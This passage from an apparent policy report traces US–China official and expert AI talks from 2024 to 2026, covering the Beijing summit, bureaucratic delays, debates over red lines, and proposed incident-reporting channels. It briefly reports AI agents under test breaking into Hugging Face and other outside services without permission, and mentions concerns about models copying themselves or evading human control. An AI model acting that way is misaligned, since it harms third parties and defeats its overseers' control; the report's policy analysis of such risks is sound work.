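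The Geneva channel lapsed in 2025, although both findings, applied mechanically, would have predicted continuity. The United States is a democracy, so even a president with a very different coalition should mostly have kept the country's commitments. The lapse does not refute either theory, because the Geneva dialogue had neither legal force nor a group of people whose income depended on it. An alliance is a formal treaty that often involves a legislature, and military planners build on it for years. Exporters and importers will lobby to protect trade.

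The research's claim about coalitions seems to carry over. Trump's supporters included technology investors and others who opposed AI regulation, and they had no stake in Biden's safety agenda. The protection that democratic institutions provide probably does not carry over, because courts and legislatures can do little to preserve a meeting that the president never schedules. This is an inference from very few cases. A proper test would collect many dialogues that leaders announced at summits and compare how many met again after a new president from the same party took office with how many did so after a change of party.

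The McGillivray and Smith theory also allows for a new president to give both countries a fresh start. This fits Xi's decision to raise AI in Busan with a president who had not taken part in the arguments at Geneva. But the new dialogue came sixteen months after the inauguration, so a new leader was not enough to produce it.

Xi remained China's president, and officials could still invoke his personal endorsement of AI talks in 2023. Keeping the same leader protects the policy better than it protects working relationships between officials, because Chinese officials do change, sometimes abruptly. Xi's government removed Foreign Minister Qin Gang in July 2023, seven months into his term, and Defence Minister Li Shangfu that October. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences dropped Liu Guozhi from its list of members. Liu had led the science and technology commission of China's top military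 body until 2021, and the Asia Society connects his removal with wider purges in the armed forces. By contrast, Zhuang Rongwen has headed the internet regulator since 2018, far longer than the American envoy's office existed.

### What Track 2 talks carried across the gap

Experts kept meeting while the governments did not. The series run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began in October 2019, and its participants published a joint glossary of AI terms in August 2024. They updated it in January 2026, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus student prize essay by Yaqi Li. The glossary gives American and Chinese definitions side by side to show where the two countries use the same word differently. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading scientists from China and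 the West. In March 2024 its participants agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval, and in July 2025 they met in Shanghai to discuss AI deception.

Li argues that these contacts survived because they did not need an official agreement or public money. Private foundations pay for the Brookings-Tsinghua series. This explains the American side well, but Chinese participants work closer to the state, and officials probably have to at least tolerate their meetings. That closeness may give a Chinese expert a better chance of getting an idea to a ministry, but it may also make an American counterpart wonder whether the expert is offering a personal view or a government position.

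The experts also have to decide what they can safely discuss. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies two dangers. Participants might help a rival build more powerful systems, or reveal capabilities of their own country's systems that their government wants to keep secret. Discussing safety research can create the first danger. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers helps it behave as intended, but also makes it more useful, including for harmful work. Discussing which research areas each country is funding could create the second.

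Guest and Williams recommend subjects such as lessons from national regulation, outside audits of models, how an AI accident might happen, and red lines. Technical exchanges are also possible on methods that do little to increase a model's power, such as detecting when a system is behaving abnormally. These subjects leave out much of what an official would need in an emergency, such as the details of a specific failure at a company.

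Expert talks can therefore maintain definitions, draft proposals and personal contacts during a gap in official talks, but not commitments. The participants know this, and a Track 2 group on the digital economy included proposals for more communication between the governments themselves in its October 2025 consensus document (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025).

It is doubtful that much of this work reached officials. China Focus points out that there is no procedure for bringing the glossary's definitions into the American standards agency's work, and that the researchers who attend these dialogues rarely mix with the security specialists who brief Congress. Li also thought that a bilateral framework might not come during Trump's presidency, but the May 2026 summit soon made that forecast out of date. According to the Asia Society, the new dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations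 led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Track 2 participants had prepared material that officials could use, but there is little evidence that they caused the official talks to restart.

### Common ground on paper

Experts preparing an agenda for officials need to know where the United States and China already agree. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for agreement in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, official standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. It leaves out international declarations in order to focus on how each country describes its priorities to a domestic audience.

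Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read each document line by line in its original language and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. For every category, two authors then separately judged whether the overlap between the countries was strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not formally measure how often coders agreed, so the grades depend a good deal on their judgement.

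| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, academics and officials together |
| Moderate | Bias; systems that fail in new conditions or that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; deliberate attacks to find weaknesses |
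| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

The United States and China agree most on ordinary product quality, which governments would not discuss in a crisis. On dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons, the two countries often used similar words for different concerns. Biden's executive order focused on how much AI adds to what a would-be weapon maker could already do. A Chinese government-linked institute tested models for dangerous information about chemicals, but classed it as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. In Siddiqui and colleagues' reading, American documents also put far more emphasis on models that might evade human control.

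Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents for their comparison in April 2024, and many of the American passages came from the executive order that Trump revoked nine months later. They acknowledge that this dates the comparison but see considerable continuity in American policy, including chip controls and a limited willingness to negotiate with Beijing. They consider the change of tone the most notable shift, citing Vice President JD Vance's remark that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

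In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a new version of its AI safety framework. According to the Asia Society, it explicitly covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This brought China's official language closer to the American concerns of 2023, just as Washington was abandoning much of that language. Similar language in official documents helps negotiators choose subjects, but it is evidently not enough to get governments to meet.

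### Talks between other powers

China also discussed AI officially with other countries. On 16 May 2024, two days after the Geneva meeting, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement in Beijing that promised regular consultations on AI. Little is public about how often their officials have met since. British and Chinese officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2025, during the gap in the American talks. Like the Geneva meeting, this single meeting is weak evidence of a lasting arrangement.

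The British talks are relevant to the American case because they suggest that Beijing was still interested in official discussions of AI with Western governments. But they were also easier to hold, since Britain does not decide whether Nvidia may sell its chips to China. The Russian promise is a weaker comparison because China and Russia are partners who both distrust American technology policy, and their talks do not face the disputes that interrupt talks between rivals.

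## The Beijing summit of May 2026 and the offices behind the talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed to restart official talks on AI, which had lapsed after a single round in Geneva two years earlier. On 19 May US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicted that the talks would begin within four to eight weeks. The first reported session took place on 20 September, about 18 weeks later. Much of the delay seems to have come from the presidents not settling which officials in each government should conduct the talks.

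### How AI reached the agenda

Bessent was already managing the trade truce with China. In March, he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Paris for two days to prepare for a summit then planned for 31 March to 2 April. Bessent warned that the war in Iran might delay the summit, according to The Standard's *Trump's Iran war duties, not China disputes, could delay Beijing summit*, and the presidents met about six weeks later than planned. In April, before the summit, Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release.

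On 24 April a US Treasury official told reporters that the presidents would discuss AI safety and threats from non-state actors, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported that the governments were considering regular talks, with Bessent leading for the American side. Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that Beijing had not yet named his counterpart. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, which summarizes the same Journal report, identifies Vice Finance Minister Liao Min as the Chinese official involved so far. Finance officials on both sides were therefore handling AI before the presidents met.

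### Did Mythos change minds?

According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article, officials said that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. The evidence of alarm in Washington is fairly good. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the Geneva dialogue, but it had not seemed interested. He said this had changed in "the past few weeks". A meeting with the heads of leading American banks about their vulnerabilities had alarmed Bessent, who privately advised that the government review future models. This helps to explain why he, as Treasury secretary, took up a subject that had belonged to the National Security Council and the State Department. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, a clear change from his administration's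 earlier approach.

The evidence about Beijing is weaker. Chinese state media were sceptical of Mythos at first but later described its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities", according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". The best sign of a change in policy came in July, when Reuters reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most powerful models because they were worried about Mythos. But Xi's remarks in Busan and the Chinese experts' calls for official talks came before Mythos, so Beijing was already willing to talk. Mythos may have made it more eager, as Sullivan believes, but he was describing Chinese motives after leaving government.

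Other motives could also have produced the talks. Bessent told CNBC that Washington could hold them because "we are in the lead" (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). Geopolitechs stresses how small that lead had become. The Commerce Department's testing center had put DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the best American ones. If Chinese companies would soon have something like Mythos, American limits on such models would achieve little without similar Chinese limits. These explanations are compatible, since an eight-month lead would let Washington negotiate with confidence but give it limited time. Mythos probably explains when Washington changed its mind, but not why Beijing was ready to accept.

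### What the summit produced

The White House fact sheet on the summit does not mention AI. It announces a Board of Trade to manage commerce in non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment to discuss investment issues. China announced the AI dialogue on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question at a regular briefing. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo said the presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI. He did not name an office, a subject or a date.

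American confirmation came only in interviews. On 14 May Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Five days later he told Reuters that the AI protocol and the trade and investment boards were the summit's most important achievements. The four-to-eight-week estimate comes from the same interview, which the Miami Herald carried as *US not in a hurry to extend China trade truce, Bessent says*.

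Trump was less definite. In the Fox News interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, he said the presidents had talked about guardrails and an agreement "could be" possible. He said it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails to a competitor, but added that he wanted some.

In May, only China had formally published the commitment, so the dialogue did not meet even the first standard of the durability test. This may also have had practical effects, because an American official who wanted to borrow experts from another department had no presidential text to cite, whereas officials working on the two boards did.

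### Why the talks took 18 weeks to begin

Bessent's estimate implied that the talks would start between mid-June and mid-July, but Beijing had not confirmed that timing. Chow (2026) reported on 11 July in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details.

The best evidence on the delay is a late-July Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), which cited five people familiar with the plans. Nine weeks after the summit, preparations were still at an early stage, and the governments had not settled the agenda, the location or most of the participants. Chinese authorities expected to deliberate for another month before deciding which ministries would take part. One source said China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones. American officials had complained at Geneva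 that China's own approach was political rather than technical.

Washington was not much better prepared. In *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), two sources expected a meeting devoted to AI in mid-September, while a Treasury spokesperson said the two sides "may meet in October". A White House official said no AI meeting was planned for mid-September (GDN Online, *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*). The two sources could not say whether He Lifeng or Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who coordinates China's technology policy, would lead the Chinese delegation.

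Trade also took up the same officials' time. On 30 July Bessent, Greer and He held a video call to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. In the public account that TTNews (2026) quotes, Bessent focused on rare earths, American farm exports and the two new boards.

Chen's sources said that Chinese officials saw the AI talks as a major deliverable of the September summit. That gave Beijing a reason to hold the first session shortly before Xi's visit on the 24th, though no official is known to have delayed it for that reason.

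Technology disputes are a less likely cause. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying an Anthropic model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. But neither government is known to have postponed a meeting over the accusation. Washington was also holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid a confrontation.

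New incidents did not speed up the preparations much either. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Such an incident can persuade leaders to hold talks, but they still have to choose a delegation.

The planned AI-only meeting did not take place before Xi's visit. Instead, Bessent and Greer discussed both AI and tariffs with He at the JPMorgan Chase headquarters in New York on 20 September.

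### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society traces such difficulties to an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. Its argument starts from what a state must be able to do before it can make a useful promise about a frontier model:

1. Specialists test the model, for example to see whether it can break into a power company's computers.
2. Security officials judge how serious a threat the result represents.
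3. An office with legal power decides whether to delay or restrict the model, after weighing the cost to industry.
4. Diplomats explain the decision to the other government.
5. The national leader backs it.

In both countries, the specialists who can test a model and the officials who have power over its release work in different offices, and usually neither group can do the other's job. Suppose a Chinese negotiator asks what Washington will do if a new model passes a certain level of hacking ability. An American tester could explain how to measure that level but could not promise a response. A cabinet secretary could, but would need the tester to determine when the model had passed it.

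The Asia Society's account of the main American offices looks roughly like this:

| US office | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Bessent's access to Trump and his mandate to lead the trade negotiations | A tradition of AI work, and enough staff |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | The government's largest group of frontier-model testers, with access to models from five leading developers | Power to license or block a model |
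| National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified expertise in cyber attack and defence, and great influence within the government | An easy place at a diplomatic table, because it is an intelligence agency |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordination of cyber policy, and a major part in drafting the June order | A remit to evaluate models |
| State Department | Diplomats and arms-control specialists | Deep expertise in testing models |
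| Energy Department | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers since 2024 | Responsibility for most other AI risks |

CAISI is the obvious technical partner for any Chinese team, but it had an unsettled year. After the White House pushed out Collin Burns in April, the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, to lead the center. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order.

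The order of 2 June was Washington's main attempt to combine expertise with authority. It set up a classified process in which the security agencies, working with CAISI, measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that passes a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government up to 30 days' access before release. By early September the government had not published the criteria for these reviews.

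The order puts testers and security officials into one process, but it is less helpful for diplomacy. Because developers take part voluntarily, an American negotiator cannot assure China that a dangerous model will stay off the market. The threshold is also secret, so the two sides could not easily use it to define a serious risk.

The American government has some authority over frontier models, and the Asia Society goes too far in calling it practically non-existent. The Society itself reports that the Commerce Department's export-control officials used existing law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because adversaries might get around its safeguards. But this authority belongs to the part of the government whose chip restrictions Beijing most resents, which makes it a poor basis for a joint safety arrangement.

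On 4 October Trump added an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. A task force that answers to the president could settle quarrels between departments. Clayton also has access to secret assessments of foreign AI programmes, but Chinese officials may hesitate to describe a domestic accident to a body run by America's intelligence chief. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel.

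### The Chinese side of the gap

China has stronger legal control over AI products than the United States, but responsibility for frontier risks is just as scattered.

| Chinese body | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Experience of international AI talks | Technical staff, and the rank to direct other ministries |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Power to register AI services and require security assessments | A remit centred on frontier risks |
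| Industry and information technology ministry | Technical standards and industrial policy | Overall authority for AI safety |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Planning, investment and coordination between agencies | A focus on model safety |
| Ministries of public security and state security | Cyber enforcement and intelligence | Openness to foreign counterparts |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | A network of leading experts and institutes, some of which test models | Official powers, and testing of its own |

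The cyberspace regulator comes closest to having both expertise and authority. It can stop an AI service from launching, which CAISI cannot do, but it works mainly on online content, data and algorithms. Some of the most relevant testing is done at other institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the laboratory has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, its results resembled Anthropic's. The two countries' testers may therefore understand each other better than the offices above them do.

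Formally pairing CAISI with CnAISDA would still be awkward, because CAISI is a government office with a director, while CnAISDA, which its members unveiled in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh suggest instead that the State Department lead for the United States with CAISI's support, and that the foreign ministry lead for China with help from the cyberspace regulator. On each side, diplomats would keep the channel running and specialists would interpret the messages.

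The choice of a senior leader matters as much as the choice of ministries. He Lifeng oversees finance and trade with the United States. Ding Xuexiang, who outranks him, oversees science and technology. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the cyberspace regulator. A warning about a runaway Chinese model might reach Xi fastest through Cai, but Cai has no public role in the talks with the United States. He Lifeng does, but he has no direct authority over the regulator or the security services.

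### AI talks inside trade talks

The two governments added AI to the existing talks between Bessent and He instead of creating a new channel. Bessent is close to Trump, He Lifeng is a member of the Politburo, and the two meet often. By late September, in addition to the summit, they had held talks in Paris and New York and spoken by video in July, whereas the leaders of the 2024 Geneva delegations met once. The Treasury also has a stake in AI safety because an AI system that breaks into banks could start a financial crisis. And a finance minister can call a counterpart without causing the alarm that a call between defence ministers might.

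The arrangement also gives each side an obvious way to use AI safety as leverage on trade. He Lifeng could offer faster work on AI incidents in return for lower tariffs, or Bessent could threaten to suspend AI meetings if China slowed its shipments of rare earths. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax its controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. Karson and Koh point out that China has previously sought concessions for joining bilateral mechanisms. They think the best protection is for both governments to see AI as about equally dangerous, so that neither needs concessions to take part.

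So far the two sides have kept the subjects apart to some extent. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the 20 September talks left out chip export controls. But that was only one meeting, held four days before a summit that both governments wanted to succeed. Keeping the subjects apart would be harder in November, when the trade truce was due to expire and the officials responsible for AI would also have to negotiate its renewal.

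Keeping the AI talks separate from the trade talks would not necessarily have protected them. The 2015 cyber dialogue was separate and still stopped during the tariff dispute of 2018. Including AI in the trade talks may even help while both presidents want a deal, because cancelling an AI meeting could put at risk a trade deal they value more. The greater weakness is probably that the arrangement depends on Bessent personally. A future Treasury secretary might have no interest in AI and would inherit few staff who worked on it.

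### Is mistrust the bigger obstacle?

The rival explanation is that better offices would not help much because each government doubts the other's motives. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* found little trust on either side before the September summit. Chinese state media were accusing the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that an AI channel would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. Sullivan said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap".

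Geopolitechs describes more specific fears among Chinese analysts. Joint testing might let American intelligence examine Chinese models and the data behind them. A later president or Congress might abandon an agreement after China had made real concessions, or use those concessions as evidence that China had broken its word. The second fear has some basis, given what happened to the Geneva dialogue.

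The Asia Society accepts that mistrust is fundamental, and claims only that weak institutions explain why talks can stall even when leaders want them. The 18-week delay fits that claim. Reports from July and September describe officials on both sides still working out who would attend and what they would discuss. The record doesn't show either side refusing a date or setting a condition for meeting, as it should if mistrust had been the direct cause.

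The two economic boards seem to offer further support. They came from the same summit and involved the same distrustful governments, but they built on established trade offices. By 20 September the two sides had agreed to put the Board of Trade into operation. "Today those notions have become reality," Greer said, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*. Bessent could report only a proposal on AI. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the Board of Trade deals with goods such as medical devices and fireworks, which neither government fears the other will use against it.

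China's AI talks with Britain in May 2025 are evidence against the Asia Society's account. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's arms-control chief, co-chaired them. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also lists participants from the planning commission, the cyberspace regulator and the science and industry ministries. Responsibility for AI was just as fragmented within the Chinese government then, but China still assembled a delegation. Choosing one was probably harder in 2026 because much more depended on what those officials might concede or reveal to the United States. Mistrust may therefore have caused some of the bureaucratic delay.

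Bureaucracy therefore seems to explain the late start better than mistrust does, though mistrust is likely to matter more once the two sides discuss inspections, access to models or the details of an accident. Fixing the bureaucratic problems can also deepen the mistrust. The June order gave American testers more influence by tying them to the NSA and a classified process. Beijing already suspects that leading American AI companies are becoming part of the US national-security system, so the order could make Chinese laboratories less willing to work with CAISI.

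## The 2026 debate over what the talks should deliver

While the two governments were choosing their delegations, experts in both countries argued over what the talks should achieve. Some wanted eventual limits on the AI each country builds, and others wanted regular talks without a written agreement. Much of the argument is about whether Beijing would keep a promise that slowed its own AI companies, and whether Washington could tell if Beijing broke one.

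### Limits or shared practice

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, makes the case for eventual limits in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the May summit. He accepts that both countries want to prevent terrorists from designing a biological weapon with AI. But he thinks an effective agreement isn't possible for now because Beijing worries more about falling behind than about misuse, and its diplomats used the Geneva talks to complain about chip controls. He adds that Beijing distrusts arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists blame for weakening the Soviet Union, and that nobody could verify an agreement if China signed one.

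McGuire wants to tighten export controls until the American lead in AI grows from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. A Chinese government that feared American AI might then accept limits on its own models in return for modest limits on America's. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander of Brookings reply that this mistakes risk reduction for arms control. They quote McGuire as though he wanted the new dialogue to negotiate such limits, but he describes the limits as a distant prospect and wants the dialogue to cover only safety and leave out export controls. He and Brookings would therefore run the first few meetings in much the same way.

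They differ over the pressure that should accompany the talks. More controls could confirm Beijing's suspicions. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. McGuire argues that the alternatives are worse, because loosening controls would bet on China's goodwill and waiting would bet on a disaster terrible enough to change its mind. His argument is weaker on verification. He says no agreement can be verified today, yet he expects a weaker China to comply because superior American models would detect cheating. He does not explain what those models would look for.

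Brookings proposes talks that require no promises, which avoids the verification problem. Specialists from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they handle a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, AI help with building weapons, and faulty output that could damage critical infrastructure. Each government would adopt whatever it found useful, for its own reasons, as both did with the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. The obvious objection is that such talks may change nothing, since each side does only what it would have done anyway.

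Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that a government that wants safe models still has to know how to test them, and that testing for dangerous abilities is a newer field in China than in the United States. He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel", and it does not depend on trust. If Chinese officials claim to take a risk seriously, American specialists can question them and often learn whether anyone in Beijing has thought hard about it. The approach works best for accidents that neither side wants. It does less about a company or ministry that understands a danger and accepts it to get ahead, and Sheehan concedes that it might prove insufficient.

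### Red lines and signatures

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the talks to prepare for crises. According to Brookings, he thinks they could set up a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Triolo does not regard this as arms control. The red lines would mostly mark conduct that the other side would treat as a crisis, and would not restrict what laboratories build. Brookings considers the mechanism too ambitious until the two sides have built a minimum of trust.

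Two participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks published proposals in September, both described in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two governments could use the same words for very different amounts of machine autonomy.

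Outsiders could not verify compliance with these red lines, just as they cannot verify compliance with the Lima sentence, because an attack looks much the same to the victim whether a person or a program ordered it. The red lines could still help after an accident, because a government whose system had crossed one would know that it had to call the other side at once, and the other side would know why it was calling.

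*AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street, gives the most cautious American advice. R Street favours dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels but opposes anything binding, citing two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, but Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, while the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons, but after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street expects AI to repeat both failures because counting a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) doesn't reliably show what the model can do, and a research programme that breaks the rules looks just like one that keeps them, so the side that cheats gains an advantage.

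The biological comparison is good, but the naval one fits less well because inspectors could count battleships and Japan left openly. The naval case shows that partners can leave, which is a risk with every agreement in this history, verifiable or not. R Street also praises the Cold War hotline, which was set up by a signed document full of binding language. Its objection therefore applies much more to limits on AI than to a written procedure for reporting accidents.

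### What each side hopes to learn

Some former American officials think the talks would be worth holding even if they produced nothing. At an Asia Society event in July, Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue was how Washington gets "visibility into where China is going". Chow also quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

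That is a sound reason for Washington to attend, but it gives Beijing an equally sound reason to send people who know very little. Thorbecke also wants visibility, but for reassurance. If each government can see what the other fears and how it is responding, neither can use suspicion as an excuse to race ahead. Reassurance works only if both sides want to share information, and a delegation that suspects the other of gathering intelligence will share as little as possible.

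Chinese experts criticise both governments. Xiao, the deputy director of a Tsinghua University security center, wrote in early September that Washington wanted to discuss shared dangers while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. Beijing, for its part, kept calling for technical talks but had not published a clear agenda or specific objectives, so the United States was shaping much of the agenda. Xiao then offers an agenda:

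- On misuse by non-state actors, the governments could list the infrastructure they want to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activity.
- On malfunctions of advanced systems, a joint technical group could compare testing methods, incident reporting and rules for responsible release.
- On wider social effects, such as those on children and jobs, the two sides could show goodwill at little political cost.

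Xiao would start with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and gradually expand them into a fuller crisis channel. In the same article, Xiao urges both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. McGuire would probably take this as proof that Beijing demands concessions in return for attending. This concession is small, though, because it concerns the timing of restrictions and would not require Washington to lift any.

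*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that the account affiliated with CCTV set two conditions of its own. The two sides should distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition, and the United States should first prove, through investigations and outside audits, that its rules bind its own companies. The Center, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, accepts the first condition and considers the second mostly met, because American states are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require audits of frontier models. Its view of the second condition is generous, since the audits don't begin until 2028 and the federal review process was still secret.

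The Center also wanted the two governments to discuss slowing frontier development. On 8 September, Bessent had already rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

### The Godek-Elmgren design

Most of the participants in this debate would accept a channel for reporting accidents. Godek and Elmgren, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, have designed one as part of a standing US-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. The dialogue would have four functions:

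1. It would develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents, so that both capitals mean the same thing by the same word.
2. Officials would routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and their own countries' rules.
3. The two sides would establish procedures for notifying each other of an incident.
4. After an incident, they would consult and review what had happened.

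Each government would appoint representatives to lead a coordinating group that runs the dialogue, much as in the old Strategic and Economic Dialogue. Subgroups with a lead agency on each side would do the detailed work. Their members would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, across both military and civilian fields. The two sides would adapt existing defence channels to handle physical accidents involving military AI, such as a drone striking a ship.

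Godek and Elmgren would introduce all this in phases. The four functions seem to have a natural order, since officials must agree on what counts as an incident before they can write a notification procedure, and somebody must report an incident before officials can review it together.

The format, with specialist groups under a main body, comes from the 1998 maritime agreement. That agreement did not help the two militaries on the first day of the 2001 collision crisis, and Beijing later froze its meetings for political reasons. The notification function addresses the first weakness but not the second. Including industry is the largest departure from the maritime model. Unlike a navy, which knows where its ships are, a government may learn of an AI accident only when a company tells it.

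In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose a narrower channel, used only for notification. They would run it through civilian agencies because military contacts are usually the first to be disrupted in a dispute. One option is a center like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from the government's model testers. Messages would be voluntary and contain only technical facts, without intelligence or findings of blame. Staff would also exchange routine messages when nothing was wrong, to keep the line working. Elmgren and Koh see some demand for such a channel in Beijing, because China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

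The design still needs a threshold for reporting. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) identify seven choices that designers of any reporting system must make, including who reports, what happens afterwards, and how far a danger must have developed before anyone reports it. Elmgren and Koh set this threshold high, defining an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response".

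### The July 2026 incidents, followed through the channel

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had got into outside organizations' systems. The example below uses the OpenAI case to show what a channel would have had to do. Its dates are real unless marked as invented, and its rules are invented.

OpenAI's agents were inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal alarm went off on 19 July, investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. Reuters'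 *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) cites a White House official as saying that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing by 23 July.

The incident would probably not have met Elmgren and Koh's definition, because nobody's life was in danger and the companies dealt with it themselves. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the American proposal of 20 September covered incidents threatening national security. Officials could argue for days about whether this was one. This example assumes that the two governments had chosen a lower and clearer threshold, under which any AI system that enters an outside organization's computers without permission counts.

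Suppose also that a company must inform its government within 24 hours of confirming that its own system was responsible, and that the government then has 24 hours to inform the other government. OpenAI's report would have been due on 21 July and the US government's message on 22 July.

The message could be short. It might read, "Between 11 and 13 July an AI system under test at an American company entered at least one outside company's computers without permission. The company has stopped the tests. No government directed the activity. We know of no affected Chinese systems and are still checking. We will send an update within 24 hours."

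Washington would not send the model, describe the security flaws before engineers had repaired them, or explain how American agencies had checked the company's account. The message would still reveal that an American laboratory had a model capable of this and had taken about a week to notice.

China's duty officer would acknowledge the message within two hours. Within three days, by 25 July, Beijing would say whether Chinese networks had seen related activity and ask any questions. It would not disclose which networks it monitors. It would have good reason to ask about other victims. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said its models had broken into accounts on four outside services.

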